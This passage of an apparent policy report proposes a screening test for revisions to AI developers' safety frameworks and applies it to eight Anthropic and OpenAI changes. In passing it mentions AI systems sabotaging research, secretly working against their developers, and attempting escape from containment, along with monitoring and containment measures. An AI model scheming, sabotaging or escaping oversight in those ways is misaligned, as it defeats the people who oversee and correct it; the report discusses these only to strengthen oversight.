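The two frameworks are not completely separate. OpenAI says that together they describe its practices, and the governance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a model's release. Rewriting this appendix would arguably modify the governance framework too. A court might or might not agree, but OpenAI could avoid the question by publishing its reasons for material changes to either document.

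One sensible reason to keep two frameworks is that a company may be more willing to set an ambitious goal if it will not be penalized for missing it. If lawmakers extended the legal duties to every voluntary promise, some developers would probably promise less. But with two frameworks, a developer can meet its legal duties in full while weakening the policy it presents to the public as its main safeguard.

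### Challenges to revisions so far

No regulator or auditor seems to have publicly challenged a revision to either company's framework. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These complaints concern OpenAI's conduct and culture, and the article mentions no dispute over changes to its framework.

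That month OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside evaluators, who will examine its models, its monitoring and how it tests whether models behave as intended. Some of this work could show that a safeguard has become less effective, but none of the four is responsible for judging amendments to the framework.

Criticism of revisions has come mainly from researchers and other readers. GovAI worried that other companies would use the third version of Anthropic's framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it thought being honest about constraints was better than leaving in promises that Anthropic would not keep. Readers also persuaded Anthropic to clarify its threshold for automated research within weeks. Anthropic had no strong reason to resist that correction, so it is weak evidence of how the company would respond if readers objected to a change that saved it money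 or let it release a model sooner.

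## A screening test for framework revisions, tried on real ones

At present, developers decide how important their own revisions are. On its website, Anthropic described version 2.1 of its safety policy (March 2025) as minor updates, including a new promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that version 2.1 also dropped an older promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic had built models at the current one. Anthropic thought the old promise added needless complexity, which is plausible, but someone who read only the website would not have known it was gone.

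The changelog can also omit important changes. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency". According to GovAI, the second version allowed this whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The changelog doesn't include this in its list of notable changes for that version.

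GovAI found the wider exception by comparing the versions closely, but its analysis covers particular revisions and offers no general criteria for judging the next one. The test below is an attempt to supply them. It is original to this report, and no developer or regulator has adopted it.

### A register of commitments

The developer first makes a numbered register of every commitment, threshold, evaluation method and reviewer's right in its framework. Each entry gives the exact wording, the date and the reason for it. Nobody can judge a cut to the nuclear plant's 12 promised emergency workers, for example, without knowing why it promised 12. When the developer rewrites the framework, it has to mark every old entry as kept, changed or dropped.

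Anthropic already does much of this for the goals in its safety roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the dated wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One entry gives the February 2026 text of a goal to find weaknesses in the company's own filters by January 2027, and records that the company met it in October 2026. A register would do the same for the policy's commitments, which are more important.

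The developer compares each edit with the current version and with a fixed older version, which it can replace only with the approver's consent. In the trial below, the fixed version for Anthropic is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), because it came just before the revisions tested.

### Six questions and four outcomes

In the screening step, the developer checks whether an edit affects any entry in the register. Spelling corrections and layout changes do not. If the edit does affect an entry, a qualified person who did not draft the edit answers six questions in writing.

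| Subject | Question | Industrial source |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Could the developer now train or deploy a model with weaker safeguards? | 10 CFR 50.54(q), on less effective emergency plans |
| Thresholds | Does the edit raise a threshold or drop a threat? | 10 CFR 50.59, seventh criterion, on limits for the barriers around the fuel |
| Methods | Does a new way of testing or measuring give a more favorable answer? | 10 CFR 50.59, eighth criterion, on methods of calculation |
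| Reviewers | Do people who check the developer see less, see it later or lose independence? | 10 CFR 50.54(a), on the independence of quality assurance staff |
| Wording | Does "will" become "aim to", or a promise become a recommendation? | 10 CFR 50.54(a), on reductions in commitment |
| Total | Does the edit loosen an entry that the developer has already loosened since the fixed version? | FDA guidance on change control plans, which compares each update with the original |

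The answers lead to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| File | The edit touches no entry | Publish the new text with a line in the changelog |
| Notify | All six answers are "no" | Also send the approver the written answers on the day of the change |
| Notify and wait | The only "yes" is on reviewers or wording, or an answer is unclear | Wait 30 days, during which the approver can require prior approval |
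| Independent prior approval | There is a "yes" on safeguards, thresholds, methods or the total | Wait for the approver's consent |

The 30-day wait and the lighter treatment of improvements come from the drug rule, 21 CFR 314.70. I followed it instead of the nuclear rule because it would be perverse to delay a developer that wanted to lower a threshold for dangerous abilities.

An improvement to one entry does not cancel a "yes" on another, just as an Energy Department contractor cannot approve a new fire risk by adding sprinklers. The developer can make the improvement immediately and seek approval only for the rest.

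The written answers should let another qualified person reach the same conclusion, and the developer must finish them before the change takes effect. The answers determine only who may approve the change.

### Results for eight changes

| Change | Answers other than "no" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: may relax safeguards if a rival lacks them | Safeguards | Prior approval |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025: excludes more insiders from its security standard | Safeguards | Prior approval |
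| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026: drops the pause commitment | Safeguards, thresholds, wording | Prior approval |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026: redefines the threshold for automated AI research | Thresholds (unclear) | Notify and wait |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026: gives its oversight trust more powers | None | Notify |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026: rewrites the threshold for novel weapons | Thresholds (unclear) | Notify and wait |
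| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026: changes the automated research threshold again | Thresholds, total | Prior approval |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026: shows unredacted risk reports to fewer employees | Reviewers | Notify and wait |

Half of these changes would need prior approval, which comes to four approvals at two companies in about 15 months. That share is far higher than at nuclear plants, where operators screen out almost all changes, but a safety framework consists mostly of promises and companies do not revise it very often.

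I answered the questions knowing what had happened after the edits, and others might answer some of them differently. Before relying on the test, I would have several people apply it separately to the same edits to see how often they agreed.

### Insiders and stolen models

In version 2.2, Anthropic made what it called a "minor revision" to a footnote on which insiders its security standard did not have to stop from stealing its models. The old footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so the standard no longer had to stop a skilled employee acting alone.

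Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the weapons threat it was worried about, large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, was more likely to come from a widely shared trick for getting around the filters than from theft. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal a model. For automated AI research, it saw the main danger as sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft.

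The argument is reasonable, though an employee who stole a model and published it would also give many people access. Anthropic says it first applied the standard to its models that same month, so it narrowed the requirement just as it had to start meeting it.

The answer to the test's question about safeguards is clearly "yes", because Anthropic could now deploy a model with less protection against insiders than before. It would have needed approval for the footnote, but might not have had to hold back the model while it waited. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed for the possibility that a model would need the stronger safeguards before they were ready, provided the company acted promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

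### The pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) shows why a rewrite should account for each entry in the old version. The table compares part of version 2.1 with version 3.0.

| Commitment in version 2.1 | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Dropped; the company promises to delay only in certain situations involving competitors |
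| Security against theft by states once AI can dramatically speed up AI development | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A written case that the company has reduced the risks to acceptable levels, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Dropped, along with the threshold |
| Thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons | Dropped |
| Testing for dangerous cyber abilities | Dropped |
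| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Kept |

Version 3.0 also added regular risk reports and the safety roadmap. Under the test, Anthropic could have introduced both immediately, but would have needed approval for most of the changes in the table.

Anthropic argued that the old policy had become unworkable. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer studies finished. Governments had done little, and RAND, a research organization, had called the highest level of security "currently not possible" in a report. The company could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

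The old policy could also discourage candor. GovAI notes that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so might have forced the company to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that the commitment had never been as firm as people thought. Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and the policy had specifically warned that Anthropic might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He acknowledged that readers could easily have got a different impression.

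This describes the old text fairly, but it is a reason to have a change test. Outsiders have little to rely on if the company can withdraw a promise whenever it likes, and they need to know beforehand how hard withdrawing it is. GovAI reports that some people trusted Anthropic's commitments less after the rewrite because the company had not corrected the impression that the pause was binding.

GovAI's main concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have sent a strong signal to governments, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies deployment would draw less attention. GovAI also pointed out that Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, but now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

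The argument was still going on in the autumn of 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, including the loss of the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including strict filters on biological content and the delay of a model called Mythos. Those decisions are evidence that the company will sometimes make sacrifices for safety without a binding rule, but outsiders can't infer from them which sacrifices it will make next time.

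The test would have sent all this to an independent approver before the change took effect, when a good objection could still have altered the text. But if the approver had refused the change, Anthropic might have left in place a promise it no longer intended to honor, which GovAI thought worse than dropping it openly.

### Relaxing safeguards because of a rival

The case for OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards resembles Anthropic's case for version 3.0, which is that one company's restraint achieves little if a less careful rival has already created the danger.

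The answer to the safeguards question is "yes" because the clause, even with the conditions OpenAI attached, lets the company deploy a model with less protection than it would otherwise require. Anthropic's wider exception of October 2024 would also have received a "yes".

An approver could examine the conditions once, as the FDA does with a change control plan, and OpenAI could later use the clause by giving notice. I expect the approver would first ask how OpenAI would measure a "meaningful" increase in risk.

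### A threshold revised three times in five months

Version 2.1 had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

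Anthropic kept examining the risk. It published a report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement, and the new policy required regular risk reports. But the policy no longer required Anthropic to show, once a model could replace a junior researcher, that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced version 3.0's threshold, two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in a single year, with two alternatives. The first is met if the models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and it is plausible that automation is largely responsible and that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

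In July, version 3.4 made the second alternative harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, and further acceleration must seem "likely" instead of possible.

Suppose we could measure progress in points on an index, and the fastest pace before AI began to help was 10 points a year. Other sources of progress then slow, so that without AI the pace would be 6 points a year. With AI it is 13. That would have been fast enough under the April text, because it is more than twice 6. Under the July text, the pace would have to reach 20, twice the earlier peak.

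Anthropic made the change with this kind of case in mind. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same rate. That is a sensible way to define an acceleration threshold. But in the example, AI accounts for more than half of all progress, and the danger that AI systems will sabotage the research they carry out does not obviously depend on how fast the field is moving. Anthropic covers that danger under a separate threshold.

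By raising the threshold, Anthropic also postponed when other parts of its policy take effect. It calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold. Most of its remaining promises to delay development apply only to such models, as does the requirement for outsiders to review a heavily redacted risk report. A register should therefore record which entries depend on each definition.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a useful section on this change and others made to the policy since the previous report. But a reader who looked only at the latest changes would miss that the company removed the entry-level threshold in February.

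### Who sees the risk reports

Version 3.2 strengthened Anthropic's oversight trust. Previously, the company only had to consult the trust when choosing outside reviewers for a risk report, but now it needs the trust's approval. The trust can also request an outside review and must receive regular briefings. The answer to every question in the test is "no", so Anthropic would only have had to notify the approver. If Anthropic later wanted to remove these powers, the answer to the question about reviewers would be "yes".

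Version 3.4, however, reduced employees' access to unredacted risk reports. Anthropic used to share them with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company was growing.

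This is a normal security precaution, but the policy also relies on employees to check the company by complaining if the public version of a report leaves out too much. If 4,000 people had regular clearance, 200 would be 5 percent of them, and the company chooses which ones. A 30-day wait seems about right. An approver could ask, for example, whether the 200 would include people outside management.

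Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public report. This makes the report more informative, but it does not help an employee who can no longer see the missing passage, so the answer to the question about reviewers is still "yes".

Comparing the February and July texts turns up two more changes:

- In February, "separate internal reviewers" had to comment on each risk report. By July, the company only had to "solicit" internal feedback. The changelog mentions a change to how it uses this feedback in version 3.1, but Anthropic's website described that version as two other minor updates and some smaller edits for style and clarity.
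- In February, a risk report had to cover an internal model that posed significantly more risk than the public ones, including the risk of chemical or biological weapons. By July, an internal model had to be covered only if it posed significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The closest changelog entry refers only to a refined approach to updates on individual models.

Anthropic may have good reasons for both. For instance, its employees are perhaps unlikely to use an internal model to make weapons. But under the test, it would have had to write the reasons down.

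These edits also show that the test's result depends on how the register is divided into entries. If internal feedback and access to unredacted reports are separate entries, each change leads to a 30-day wait. If both belong to one entry called "internal scrutiny of risk reports", the July change needs prior approval because it loosens an entry that the company had already loosened.

### When a threshold moves in two directions

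The rewritten weapons threshold in version 3.3 is the hardest case. The old text covered AI that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with experts to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new text covers only AI that can substitute for the scarce experts who are currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons. To meet the threshold, the model must let a well-resourced team do everything from design to use without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have needed.

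The new threshold seems to require more ability, because a model could help a team significantly without replacing such a specialist. But it requires less harm, since the new text includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19. A model that could replace a specialist in designing a weapon of that kind would cross only the new threshold. A model that gave useful but limited help with something much worse might cross only the old one.

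Anthropic may be right that the new text better tracks the threat, but its explanation does not show which models would be treated differently. The company could have applied both definitions to its existing models and reported whether any result changed. This resembles the NRC's requirement to analyze a plant with the same method before and after a change, and it would be the most useful thing to do during the 30-day wait. If any model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the approver should require prior approval.

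A stricter test would require approval whenever the developer could not rule out a weakening, as the Energy Department's does. I think that would be too strict for thresholds, because almost any more precise definition will exclude some cases that the vague version might have included.

### Sound changes that the test would delay

Version 3.1 was a good change that cleared up the ambiguity in the research threshold, but it would have had to wait a month because it is unclear whether the new definition was stricter. The definition added a second way to cross the threshold but also changed the pace against which the company compares progress. Leaving the ambiguous text in force for that month would probably have done little harm, and the developer could have published its intended reading in the meantime.

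Delay would matter more if a commitment turned out to be harmful. Suppose a framework required the developer to publish details of its tests, and the developer then found that those details helped people build weapons. The developer should be able to suspend publication at once, tell the approver and seek approval afterwards, much as an Energy Department contractor can restrict work as soon as it finds an error in its safety analysis.

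The question about wording could also discourage useful goals. Anthropic credits the firm requirements in its old policy with pushing it to develop better filters, which is a good reason to care whether "will" becomes "aim to". But it also reports meeting its non-binding goal on finding weaknesses in those filters nearly three months early. If every ambitious goal were hard to change once registered, the company might set easier ones. The register should mark goals as goals from the start, so that the developer can revise them freely but can't turn an existing commitment into a goal without answering the question about wording.

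### How a developer could game the test

A developer could easily avoid the test by moving a commitment out of the framework and into a blog post or a technical report. The register should therefore cover a commitment wherever the developer puts it, just as the NRC's test still applied to emergency plans when they were moved onto wall charts.

It is harder to stop a developer from changing how it acts without changing the text. None of the eight changes got a "yes" on the methods question, probably because Anthropic's policy no longer specifies particular tests. To catch a switch to an easier test, the register would have to include the methods described in each risk report and any formal interpretations of the policy. That would mean many more entries and evaluations.

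A developer could also loosen several entries slightly at the same time. Each change might lead only to a 30-day wait, and the question about the total would not apply because it covers repeated changes to the same entry. The approver could catch this by comparing the whole framework with the fixed version once a year.

The most effective way to game the test is to promise very little. A developer whose framework promises to "take appropriate measures" can do almost anything without changing an entry, while one that makes specific promises has to justify every commitment it weakens. Anthropic would have faced so many questions partly because it had written down many commitments. A test for revisions therefore needs a minimum standard for what a framework must contain, or the companies with the vaguest frameworks will pass most easily.

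## Whether the test can work without a licensing regulator

The main reason to doubt that change control can work for AI safety frameworks is that a developer could probably ignore the six screening questions and face only some criticism online. By contrast, a nuclear operator that gets change control badly wrong can be barred from running its reactors, as Millstone's was.

### The case against transfer

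Nuclear change control starts from a safety analysis that the NRC has accepted, whereas no outside body has accepted an AI developer's framework. Comparing a revision with an older version can show whether the developer now promises less, but not whether the older promises were adequate. A developer whose first framework was too weak could pass the test at every revision and still be unsafe.

Developers can't estimate how often the harms that worry them most would happen. Reactor operators have decades of records on valves and pumps, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a model will help someone build a biological weapon. Developers would therefore have little data for applying a limit like "more than a minimal increase".

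Methods also go out of date quickly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the safety rules OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026 dated from 2023, when many of the risks were still theoretical. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a newer OpenAI proposal to base shared capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A new training technique could therefore make such a threshold too lenient without anyone editing the framework.

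The hardest objection is that developers have an incentive to call their revisions minor, because answering "yes" to a screening question may mean waiting weeks for approval. They could also do this without being dishonest, since people can mistake a major change for a minor one, as happened with the Flixborough bypass.

### How well the industrial replies hold up

The US government requires chemical plants to review their own changes without licensing the plants, so a review requirement is possible without a licensing regulator. The evidence that these reviews work is much weaker, as the case of the valves at Geismar shows. But anyone can compare two published versions of a safety framework, while outsiders rarely see a chemical plant's reviews. If the developer also had to publish its six answers, critics could challenge a bad one immediately.

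The nuclear tests for emergency plans and quality assurance do not use accident frequencies, and neither do the six screening questions, so the lack of such frequencies is less of a problem. However, the NRC had already accepted the emergency plans and defined the functions they had to perform, and some operators of closed reactors still got the comparison wrong.

For methods that change every few months, an approver could approve a procedure for changing them in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it completes 60 of 100 tasks, and the developer wants to replace the tasks because the answers have leaked. An agreed plan could require the developer to run both sets on the same five models, using versions of the old tasks that had not leaked. If a model crossed the threshold on the old tasks but not on the new ones, the developer would need approval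 for the replacement. The plan would handle routine updates but not a danger its writers had not foreseen, and someone would still have to approve the plan itself.

### Risk reports and safety cases as baselines

A framework mostly contains promises, so it describes a developer's actual safeguards poorly. Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, describe them better. They cover the models' abilities, the safeguards and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also has to disclose noteworthy departures from the reports, so each one works somewhat like a final safety analysis report (FSAR).

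But Anthropic doesn't need anyone outside the company to accept its risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. When Anthropic uses external reviewers, it asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may disagree with its central claims, but they cannot reject the report. GovAI describes the company as "grading its own homework". Each new report also updates the baseline, so a reader who wanted to measure gradual change would have to keep an old report for comparison.

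A safety case might do better. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A good safety case connects each claim to its evidence, so a reviewer can work out which claims would lose support if the developer made a change.

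In September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure, which OpenAI was introducing internally. Someone from another team writes a dissent looking for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company should be ready to pause every affected run. This resembles the Energy Department's procedure for a safety analysis that turns out to be wrong.

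Suppose the written case for a training run relies on the model having no live internet access, which OpenAI now considers the responsible approach for frontier training. A team then wants to let the model search the web. The written case would show that this change removes support for the containment claim, so the change could not be screened out of further review. If the developer had promised only "appropriate containment", the team could argue that nothing had changed.

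These safety cases are difficult to use as a baseline for several reasons. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A safety case for one model may therefore provide little evidence about its successor.

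In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but did not think following all of them would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. He wanted a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even when the safeguards stopped it. That would be a sensible trigger for reopening a safety case, because a blocked escape shows that the model tried to get out, even though the containment worked.

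A developer could use its framework as the baseline for its promises and its safety cases as the baseline for its safeguards. Neither would be a safety basis approved by an outside regulator. At OpenAI, for instance, everyone who can veto a safety case works for the company.

### Candidate approvers

| Candidate | Independence | Technical access | Can it refuse a revision? | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
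| Anthropic's board and trust | Partial; both are part of the company's governance | Risk reports and internal feedback, with regular briefings for the trust | The board can; the trust cannot | Company rules |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Separate organizations working under agreements with OpenAI | Deep, but within an agreed scope | No | Agreements with OpenAI |
| Auditors under Illinois law | Third parties retained by the developer | Untested until 2028 | No | State law |
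| EU AI Office | Public body | Unredacted frameworks, and more on request | Not beforehand | EU law |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Outside firms hired by the developer | Not specified in detail | No | Voluntary |

Anthropic's board has the clearest power to refuse revisions, and it approved five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The changelog lists only adopted versions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board ever rejected one or demanded changes. Giving the trust a veto over any revision for which the test's answer is "yes" would be a modest reform, provided that the trust could also block removal of the veto.

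### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's four evaluators have much better technical access than most outsiders. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes the terms of the November 2026 agreements. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of the company's models.

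These assessments could reveal that a claim in a safety case is false, which comparing two documents cannot do. But none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR's assignment is narrower than the one it proposed, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo may publish unfavorable findings, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

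Boeing's approvers were also restricted in whom they could talk to, though they were employees and had the power to approve designs. The climate at OpenAI may make staff even more cautious. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that in October the company defended the firings, saying the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and had not been punished for raising concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Even if OpenAI is right about the facts, an employee might now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a weakened safeguard.

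The agreements also fall short of the employee-like access for evaluators that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. They are pilots, so OpenAI could still widen them. For change control, the most useful addition would be a right to see proposed revisions to the framework and comment on them publicly before they take effect.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring annual independent audits. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that from 2028, large developers must hire third parties to audit their compliance, and must publish a redacted summary and share the reports with the state's emergency agency and attorney general. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), New York requires only one audit, when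 a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. That audit could not cover later revisions to the developer's framework.

An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, not whether the framework has become weaker. But the law also requires the framework to explain what triggers an update and how the developer revisits the text. A developer could include the screening test in that explanation, and the auditor would then have to check each year whether the developer had answered the test's questions and waited when required.

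Writing the test into a developer's own framework would give it some legal force without a new law. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) notes that from January 2027 developers may not materially misrepresent their compliance with their frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The developer could still delete the test in its next revision, unless the test also required approval for its own removal.

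TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The bill's House sponsor replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet's objection is reasonable for judging whether a model is safe, but checking whether "will" became "aim to" is much less subjective. Written criteria would reduce the subjectivity further, though auditors could still disagree about a revision that makes a threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another.

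In 2025, a California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors, which would help developers find an auditor but give the auditor no power over revisions. Another bill introduced that year, SB 813, would in its original form have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A certifier could be a more effective approver than a registered auditor if developers valued the certificate and could lose it by weakening their safeguards. But developers might look for the most lenient certifier.

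### The AI Office and the White House accord

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position of the existing candidates, because it is independent of the developers and the Commission can fine them. But it cannot delay a revision, and any objections it had raised by December 2026 were apparently private.

The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker. Six companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no regulatory requirements. It also has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

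Most of this had not yet happened by early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by January 31, 2027. The auditor is to assess whether a company's controls work as intended. If the company lowers its standard for what the controls should do, the auditor could still truthfully report that they work as intended.

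Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could write common criteria for revisions, much as the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote guidelines that the NRC later adopted. But the NRC, as a regulator, could reject the parts it disliked.

### Would licensing be better?

Licensing would provide the approver that AI safety frameworks lack. Anthropic comes close to recommending it in its policy, which says that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. OpenAI has proposed that companies prove their safeguards are sufficient before a model passes an agreed capability threshold, but InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how this would be enforced and what role governments would play. Florida's attorney general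 went further and asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails.

The argument for licensing is strongest where restraint would make a developer lose ground to competitors, as with Anthropic's old pause commitment. If every developer needed one agency's approval to weaken a safeguard, a company could keep a burdensome one without worrying that its competitors would quietly drop theirs.

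Others think licensing is premature, or harmful in the form the United States has tried. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed (Fortune, 2026). Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI strategy, argues that the review became compulsory licensing in practice. The administration had revoked public access to one Anthropic model, and OpenAI was apparently limiting another at the government's request. Nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission, and the government had too few technical experts to write a good standard quickly.

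By September a framework for the reviews existed, but it was confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. A secret standard cannot serve as a public baseline, because outsiders cannot tell whether a revision departs from it. Secrecy may still be justified for some tests, since publishing them could help a developer train its models to pass.

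The administration then seemed to change direction. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the September accord as a move toward what the president called "self-policing". A developer that had built its procedures around federal approval in July would have had to reconsider them within three months, whereas nuclear operators know what the current rule is.

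These are good reasons for a regulator not to license developers while its criteria are unpublished and its staff inexperienced, but they are weaker reasons against requiring approval for a narrow set of framework changes. An agency could judge whether a developer had dropped a safeguard without deciding whether every new model was safe. It would still need staff who understood the methods. Otherwise it would be in the same position as the inspectors at San Onofre, who had access to the calculations but not the expertise to question them.

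Part of the problem may be something no approver can fix. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving, thinks AI companies need the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he does not think new rules alone will be enough, because he sees the problem as cultural. The Geismar plant's experience supports his view, since its staff treated a required review as a formality.

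### What each arrangement could support

| Arrangement | Parts of change control it could support | What it would need to do more |
|---|---|---|
| Board and trust | The register, written answers and internal approval | A trust veto over weakening |
| Embedded evaluators | Checks on safeguards, safety cases and new test methods | Access to proposed revisions and freedom to publish objections |
| Illinois auditors | A yearly check that the developer followed its own change test | A framework that contains the test |
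| EU AI Office | Notice, requests for evidence and later enforcement | Power to hold a revision during a waiting period |
| White House accord auditors | Inspection of whether current controls work | Common criteria and published findings |
| Industry standards body | Shared definitions and screening questions | Independence from the companies that set it up |
| Licensing agency | Every part, including prior approval | Public criteria and enough expert staff |

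A developer could create a limited form of prior approval now by signing a contract with an outside reviewer. The developer would agree not to adopt any revision with a "yes" on safeguards, thresholds, methods or the total without the reviewer's consent. Cancelling the contract would have to require long notice, perhaps a year, because otherwise the developer could cancel it and weaken the framework on the same day.
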